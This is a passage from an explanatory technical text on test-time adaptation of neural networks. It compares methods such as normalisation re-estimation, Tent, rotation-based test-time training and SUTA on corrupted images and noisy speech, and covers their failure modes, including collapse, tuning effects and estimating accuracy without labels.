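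Correction can help if the network is still sensitive to the mismatch. The mismatch must also be identifiable from the input and approximately reversible, meaning that some operation brings the input back into the familiar range without destroying the content. Vocal tract length meets these last two conditions well, since one number describes most of the change and a speaker provides thousands of frames from which to estimate it. Loud noise meets them poorly because it can mask quiet sounds completely.

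The missing high frequencies in the 2013 experiment are easy to detect because the top seven filters stay at 0 throughout the recording, but they cannot be recovered exactly. The sounds "s" and "f" differ mainly in the high frequencies, so one narrowband frame can match several wideband ones. Filling in the wrong version would give the network evidence for the wrong sound.

But the network may not need the true values. Mixed training had shown that the lower frequencies contain most of the information needed for recognition. Any filling that resembles familiar input and doesn't bias the network towards a wrong sound might therefore recover some of the lost accuracy. Yu and colleagues did not report testing this.

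The older corrections would probably not work here. Stretching the frequency axis by the largest factor, 1.18, would raise the upper limit of the speech only from 4 to about 4.7 kHz. An affine transform could in principle estimate the upper filters from the lower ones, but it would have to learn this from a first transcript with about one error for every two words. An extra input marking the speech as narrowband would be useless to a network trained only on wideband speech, because the network would never have learned weights for that input.

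A more promising option is a separate network that predicts the upper filters from the lower ones. Developers can remove the high frequencies from any wideband recordings and train the network to restore them, without needing transcripts. However, they have to know about the mismatch beforehand, and if they do, they could also add narrowband copies to the recogniser's training data. The separate network is therefore mainly useful in front of a recogniser they cannot retrain, such as a commercial service.

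## Can the network adapt itself to the test data?

Developers who can change a network's weights can also let a program adjust the network, rather than the input, while the network is in use. Researchers call this test-time adaptation. The test data come without correct answers, so the program can instead guide its adjustments by the statistics of the network's internal values, the confidence of the network's predictions, or the network's performance on a side task that supplies its own answers.

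### Re-estimating normalisation statistics

A batch normalisation layer turns each unit's total x into

γ(x − μ)/σ + β

The average μ and standard deviation σ normally come from the training data, and training also sets the scale γ and shift β. The simplest adaptation method replaces μ and σ with values computed from the current batch of test inputs.

Suppose a unit's totals had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in training, and fog changes the mean to 6 and the standard deviation to 2. Normalizing with the stored training statistics turns a total of 8 into (8 − 2)/1 = 6, an extreme value for the layers above. Normalizing with the new statistics turns it into (8 − 6)/2 = 1, a typical value. The correction is exact if the fog only shifts and stretches the totals, and it doesn't depend on the network's predictions.

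However, it assumes that the batch contains the usual mixture of content. If a unit's total is 4 for cats and 0 for everything else, its average over a batch of only cats is 4, and subtracting that average removes the evidence that the pictures show cats.

Applying this method to the input itself might help with the 2013 narrowband speech, because it resembles how Mac and colleagues subtracted each filter's average over a recording.

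### Minimising entropy

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, added a second step that makes the network more confident. The entropy of a prediction is

H = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c

where p_c is the probability of class c. It is 0 when the network is certain and ln 10, or about 2.3, when ten classes are equally likely. On corrupted photographs, predictions with lower entropy were more often correct, so Wang and colleagues used entropy as a substitute for the missing labels.

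For each batch, Tent computes new values of μ and σ, makes its predictions, and then adjusts γ and β in every normalisation layer to lower the average entropy. These parameters make up less than 1% of the network, and all the other weights stay fixed. The adjustment takes effect from the next batch.

A small example shows how one such step can help or harm. Suppose a network distinguishes cats from dogs, and z is its total for "cat" minus its total for "dog". The probability of a cat is then p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The only adjustable parameter is a number b, initially 0, that the network adds to z for every picture. A step of size η changes b by

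η × average of z p(1 − p)

In a batch of two pictures with z = 1.5 and z = −0.2, the probabilities of a cat are 82% and 45%. As b increases from 0, the average entropy initially falls at a rate of (0.224 − 0.050)/2 = 0.087, so a gradient step of size 4 raises b to 0.35. The probabilities become 86% and 54%, and the average entropy falls from 0.58 to 0.54.

If both pictures show cats, the step has corrected the second prediction. If both show dogs, it has made the wrong first prediction more confident and changed the second from right to wrong. The step is the same in both cases because entropy doesn't depend on the true classes.

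A network that predicts the same class with certainty for every input also has an entropy of 0, the lowest possible value. Wang and colleagues try to avoid such trivial solutions by adjusting only parameters that all the inputs in a batch share, which makes these solutions harder to reach but doesn't rule them out.

### Training on a side task

In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a network whose lower layers feed two branches. One branch recognises the object in a picture. The other predicts whether a program has turned the picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the correct answer is known because the program sets the rotation.

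For each test picture, the program makes randomly cropped and mirrored copies, rotates them, and computes the rotation branch's loss. It then updates the shared layers with ten gradient steps to reduce that loss. The object branch classifies the picture using the updated layers, and the program restores the original weights. An online version takes one step per picture and keeps the changes. Unlike Tent, the method requires developers to prepare the network during its original training.

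Better rotation predictions don't automatically mean better object recognition. If ∇ℓ_main and ∇ℓ_side are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the shared weights, a small step on the side task changes the main loss by about

−η ⟨∇ℓ_main, ∇ℓ_side⟩

The step therefore helps when the inner product of the gradients is positive. Sun and colleagues prove a version of this for smooth convex losses. Their networks don't satisfy that condition, but the average inner product still had a correlation of 0.93 with the improvement across 75 combinations of corruption type and severity. Calculating the inner product requires labels, so a user can't check beforehand whether it is positive.

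Adaptation can fail to help when the side task is unsuitable for the images. On video frames, it raised accuracy for dogs from 15.5% to 21.6%, but accuracy for aircraft stayed at 70.2%. Many of the aircraft pictures had black margins that revealed the rotation, and an aircraft against the sky can look natural at any angle.

### Results on corrupted images

Wang and colleagues compared these methods on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table shows the average error rate over 15 types of corruption at the highest severity. Pseudo-labelling trains the network on its own confident predictions as if they were correct.

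| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 40.8% | 67.2% |
| Rotation side task | 17.5% | 45.0% |
| New normalisation statistics | 17.3% | 42.6% |
| Pseudo-labelling | 15.7% | 41.2% |
| Tent | 14.3% | 37.3% |

Most of Tent's improvement comes from the new statistics, which account for 23.5 of its 26.5 points on CIFAR-10-C. Much of the original failure apparently came from shifted and stretched internal values. The table is somewhat favourable to adaptation, because Tent adapted to the whole test set before making its final predictions. On the corrupted version of ImageNet, where Tent adapted as the pictures arrived, its error rate was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for new statistics alone.

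Adaptation helps less with natural differences in the data. CIFAR-10.1 is a second test set collected by the same procedure as the original, yet networks make about twice as many errors on it, for reasons nobody has identified. Tent did not reduce the error rate on this set. The rotation task lowered it from 16.7% to 15.9%, a difference of 16 pictures out of 2,000.

An adapted network doesn't have to be invariant to the corruption. Sun and colleagues compared their online version with a method that trained on clean pictures and the entire unlabelled test set together. The online version had lower error rates on 13 of the 15 corruptions, even though it had less information. They suggest this was because the other method had to find one representation that worked for both clean and corrupted pictures, while theirs could discard what worked only on clean ones.

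### Adapting to one utterance

Speech networks usually use layer normalisation, which already computes its statistics from each input, so there are no stored values to replace. Entropy minimisation still works, because one recording contains many frames that can serve as a batch. Lin, Li and Lee (2022) introduced one such method, SUTA, in *Listen, Adapt, Better WER*. They used a version of wav2vec 2.0 trained on 960 hours of audiobooks to predict a character for each frame.

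For each utterance, SUTA starts from the original weights and takes ten gradient steps on a mixture of two losses. The first is the average entropy of the frames, excluding those in which the network's most probable output is "no character". The second penalises frames in which several characters have substantial probability. For each frame, it equals 1 − Σ_c p_c², which is 0.5 for two equally likely characters and 0.18 for probabilities of 90% and 10%.

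| Test recordings | No adaptation | Pseudo-labelling | SUTA | Relative reduction with SUTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks (harder LibriSpeech set) | 8.6% | 8.3% | 7.3% | 15% |
| The same with weak added noise | 13.9% | 13.1% | 10.9% | 22% |
| The same with stronger added noise | 24.4% | 23.1% | 16.7% | 32% |
| Sentences in noisy places (CHiME-3) | 31.2% | 30.4% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Volunteers' recordings (Common Voice) | 36.8% | 36.3% | 31.2% | 15% |
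| TED talks | 13.2% | 12.8% | 11.9% | 10% |

Before computing the losses, SUTA divides the network's totals by 2.5, which makes its probabilities less extreme. Without this division, the error rate on CHiME-3 fell only to 29.9%. The formula from the cat and dog example explains why. A confident prediction with z = 5 contributes 0.03 to the step and an uncertain one with z = 1.5 contributes 0.22, so the least reliable predictions affect the step most. After the division, the two predictions contribute 0.08 and 0.05.

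The gain was about 12% for utterances shorter than two seconds and 17.5% for longer ones. A larger network trained on audiobooks with data augmentation had an error rate of 29.9% on Common Voice without adaptation, slightly lower than SUTA's 31.2%. Better training can therefore reduce errors as much as adaptation does, though the two can be combined.

Later methods changed the loss. *SGEM* (2023) first searches for the most plausible transcript and then reduces the entropy of the predictions along it, instead of treating each frame separately. Computation time and memory remain problems for large recognisers. SUTA needs about 0.12 seconds of computation per second of speech, and *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) reports that most speech methods must still backpropagate through the feature encoder, which takes too much memory for the largest models.

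### Small batches and changing conditions

An average over n independent values has a typical error of σ/√n, which is an eighth of a standard deviation for 64 pictures and half of one for four. In experiments with Tent on CIFAR-10-C, *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023) found that performance varied considerably for batches of 1 to 16 pictures and much less for batches of 16 to 128. Those networks used layer normalisation, so unreliable batch averages can't be the only reason. The direction of the entropy step also becomes erratic when it depends on only a few predictions.

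Newer methods handle small batches better. *The Golden Subspace* (2026) recommends batches of at least 16 to 32 but reports reasonable results with four. In *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025), adaptation slightly raised accuracy on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings and other renditions, from 41.8% to 43.5% with one picture at a time and to 43.6% with 64.

Changing conditions are harder because an adjustment that suits one kind of input can harm performance on the next. *Active Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) applied Tent, with ten steps per batch, to a network that was trained on photographs and then given paintings, cartoons and sketches, in that order.

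| Test pictures | Before adaptation | After paintings | After cartoons | After sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 99.7% | 95.5% | 87.4% | 62.6% |
| Paintings | 59.4% | 64.9% | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Cartoons | 28.0% | 55.9% | 56.7% | 40.6% |
| Sketches | 42.9% | 37.0% | 26.3% | 13.6% |

Adapting to paintings doubled the accuracy on cartoons, so some of the adjustment carried over. But accuracy on sketches fell before the network had received any sketches, and adapting to them then halved it again. Taking ten steps per batch, rather than Tent's usual one, probably made the decline faster.

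The mixture of classes can change too. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) warns that adaptation may collapse when class frequencies differ greatly from those the model assumes.

### Collapse over long runs

Most early tests were too short to reveal what happens after weeks of use. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) built streams of 7.5 million ImageNet images in which one corruption gradually replaces another while the difficulty stays constant. It defines collapse as accuracy falling below that of the unadapted network. The table shows the average accuracy of a ResNet-50.

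| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New normalisation statistics | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Tent ended up far worse than no adaptation. Re-estimating the statistics avoided collapse because it starts afresh with each batch, so errors can't accumulate. EATA skips uncertain or repetitive predictions and penalises changes to the weights. It remained stable with this network but collapsed with a vision transformer, whose accuracy on the medium stream was 38.5% with EATA and 42.0% without adaptation.

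RDumb uses EATA's rules for skipping predictions, drops its penalty, and restores the original weights after every 1,000 batches of 64 pictures. Resetting works because adaptation is fast. In tests on separate corruptions, accuracy peaked after about 12,500 pictures and then declined slowly. RDumb matched or beat every method that Press and colleagues compared it with.

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) found the same long-run decline on drawings and other natural changes of style. The decline occurred even in newer methods that should resist it, which train the network on the predictions of a slowly changing average of its past versions. The paper also argues against resets, because accuracy drops sharply after each one and no single reset interval suits every stream.

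### The effect of tuning

Adaptation methods have settings such as the step size, and researchers often choose them using labels that a user wouldn't have. Lin and colleagues, for example, chose SUTA's settings on the audiobooks with stronger noise, the test set where it then gained the most. The other five results are fairer because Lin and colleagues kept the same settings for them.

*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) found that the result of adaptation depends crucially on the step size and the number of passes through the data, and that well-tuned simple methods can match sophisticated ones. Good settings are hard to select, partly because each update changes the network that processes the next batch, according to *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023), a comparison of ten methods.

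Choosing settings without labels reduces the gains but doesn't always eliminate them. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024) tested MEMO, which lowers the entropy of the average prediction over altered copies of a picture. On CIFAR-100-C, the network was 53.6% accurate without adaptation. MEMO reached 61.3% with the best settings and 59.3% to 61.1% with settings chosen by other rules. Another method, LAME, did slightly worse than no adaptation. The ranking of methods could also change with the selection rule, so small differences between published methods are weak evidence that one is better.

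Many comparisons also ignore running time, which gives slower methods an advantage. *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training* (2022) reports that its own method, TTAC, takes two to five times as long as Tent, which is already slower than ordinary prediction. *Tempora* (2026) therefore includes adaptation time when it evaluates nine methods.

### Does adaptation help least where mismatch is greatest?

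Entropy minimisation strengthens what the network already predicts, so it should help most when the mismatch between training and test data is moderate. It should do little under a mild mismatch, because there are few errors to correct, and should do little or make performance worse under an extreme one, because most predictions are wrong.

The streams of Press and colleagues fit this pattern. RDumb gained 15.2 points over the unadapted network on the easy stream, 21.6 on the medium one and 8.1 on the hard one. New statistics alone account for 8.5, 10.6 and 5.3 of these points. The remaining 6.7, 11.0 and 2.8 points come from entropy minimisation, which depends on the network's predictions and helps least on the hard stream.

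In tests with less extreme mismatch, the benefit of adaptation only increases as the mismatch grows. SUTA removed 15% of the errors on audiobooks without added noise and 32% with the stronger noise, although its tuning favoured the stronger noise. On pictures with artificial snow, *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training* found that Tent lowered the error rate from 9.5% to 8.8% at the mildest level and from 21.9% to 13.9% at the most severe. Even at the most severe level, the unadapted network classified about 78% of the pictures correctly.

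Adaptation can also make a severe failure worse. When Wang and colleagues applied Tent to a network trained on handwritten digits and tested on photographs of house numbers, the error rate rose from 71.3% to 79.8%. When the network was trained on house numbers and tested on handwritten digits, Tent reduced the error rate from 18.2% to 8.2%.

However, most predictions don't have to be right for adaptation to work. The unadapted network was wrong on 83% of the pictures in the medium stream, yet adaptation helped a great deal. That stream has 1,000 classes, so 17% accuracy is 173 times better than guessing, whereas 29% accuracy on house numbers, which have ten classes, is less than three times better. The predictions that drive the update only need to point it in the right direction on average. RDumb makes this more likely by ignoring the most uncertain predictions.

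The 2013 wideband network had a word error rate above 50% on narrowband speech, whereas the highest starting rate in the SUTA experiments was 36.8%. The SUTA results therefore don't show that entropy minimisation would have fixed the wideband network. Training on labelled narrowband speech removed most of the extra errors, but without labels, the same correction would have had to come from the network's own poor predictions.

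### Which layers to change

Some changes can be undone at the bottom of the network. Suppose every input x becomes Mx + c, where M is a matrix with an inverse. Replacing the first layer's weights W with WM⁻¹ and its bias b with b − WM⁻¹c gives

WM⁻¹(Mx + c) + b − WM⁻¹c = Wx + b

Everything above the first layer then works as before. A change in class frequencies should instead be corrected in the output layer. If the pictures of each class look the same but one class's share rises from π to π′, the correction is to add ln(π′/π) to that class's total there. For a rise from 10% to 50%, that is 1.6. Changing the early layers would only disturb representations that were already correct.

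Lin and colleagues' results on noisy speech are consistent with this reasoning. Adapting only the convolutional layers at the bottom of the network lowered the error rate on CHiME-3 from 31.2% to 25.1%. Adapting only the normalisation layers lowered it to 28.8%, and adapting all the weights lowered it to 26.7%. Adapting all the weights may have worked less well than adapting only the convolutional layers because one utterance is too little data for so many parameters.

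When the test data changed from computer-rendered objects to photographs, which differ in more than noise or brightness, Tent's adjustments to the normalisation layers lowered the error rate from 56.1% to 45.6%. Changing every layer except the final classifier lowered it to 39.6%. But on the corrupted pictures, changing all the weights never improved on the unadapted network. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* found that adjusting the normalisation parameters works best for convolutional networks, while adjusting all the weights works best for vision transformers.

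For missing high frequencies, the 2013 experiment suggests starting near the input, because the advantage of mixed training already appeared in the first layer.

### Using a few labelled examples

A single label can resolve the ambiguity in the cat and dog example. If someone labels the first picture as a dog, ordinary training lowers b by 0.82 times the step size, whereas the entropy step raised it.

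A network adapted on only a few examples may fit them and forget what it learned before. One remedy is to penalise the KL divergence between the adapted network's outputs and the original network's. According to *Summary and Future Directions*, a 2013 study by Yu and others used this penalty to adapt a dictation system, which then made 3% to 20% fewer errors, depending on how many sentences were available for adaptation.

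*Active Test-Time Adaptation* proposes requesting labels for a few test inputs during use, and *WISE-ATTA* (2026) studies when to spend a limited budget of requests. Adaptation can still fail with these labels. In one variant of WISE-ATTA, a ResNet-50 had an error rate of 52.2% on ImageNet-R and 98.6% on ImageNet-A. The second figure exaggerates the problem, because the photographs in ImageNet-A were selected for being ones that a ResNet-50 gets wrong. A vision transformer had an error rate of 71.2% on the same photographs.

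A few labels also help check whether adaptation is working. With 100 labelled pictures, an accuracy of about 34% has a margin of error of roughly 9 points. This is precise enough to detect Tent's collapse to 4% on the easy stream, but far too imprecise to confirm a gain of 1.7 points.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Before adaptation, entropy is a useful indicator of the loss. Wang and colleagues found that it rises with the severity of corruption, closely tracking the loss. It becomes a much less useful indicator once a program starts minimising it. Across 75 combinations of corruption and severity, the change in entropy during adaptation had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with the change in the loss.

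*Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) describes another method, AETTA, which estimates accuracy from disagreement: it repeats each prediction with some units randomly switched off and checks how often the answer changes. Disagreement alone would miss a complete collapse, because a network that always predicts the same class never changes its answer. A program can catch that case by counting how often each class is predicted, provided it knows roughly how common the classes should be. Monitoring the weights is less useful, because Press and colleagues found that the weights grow very large during long runs, but only after accuracy has collapsed.

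All these estimates need an assumption about how the data have changed. In the cat and dog example, the network produces the same outputs whether the two pictures show cats or dogs, so any estimate based on those outputs alone is the same in both cases. Yet after the entropy step, the network's accuracy is 100% in one case and 0% in the other.
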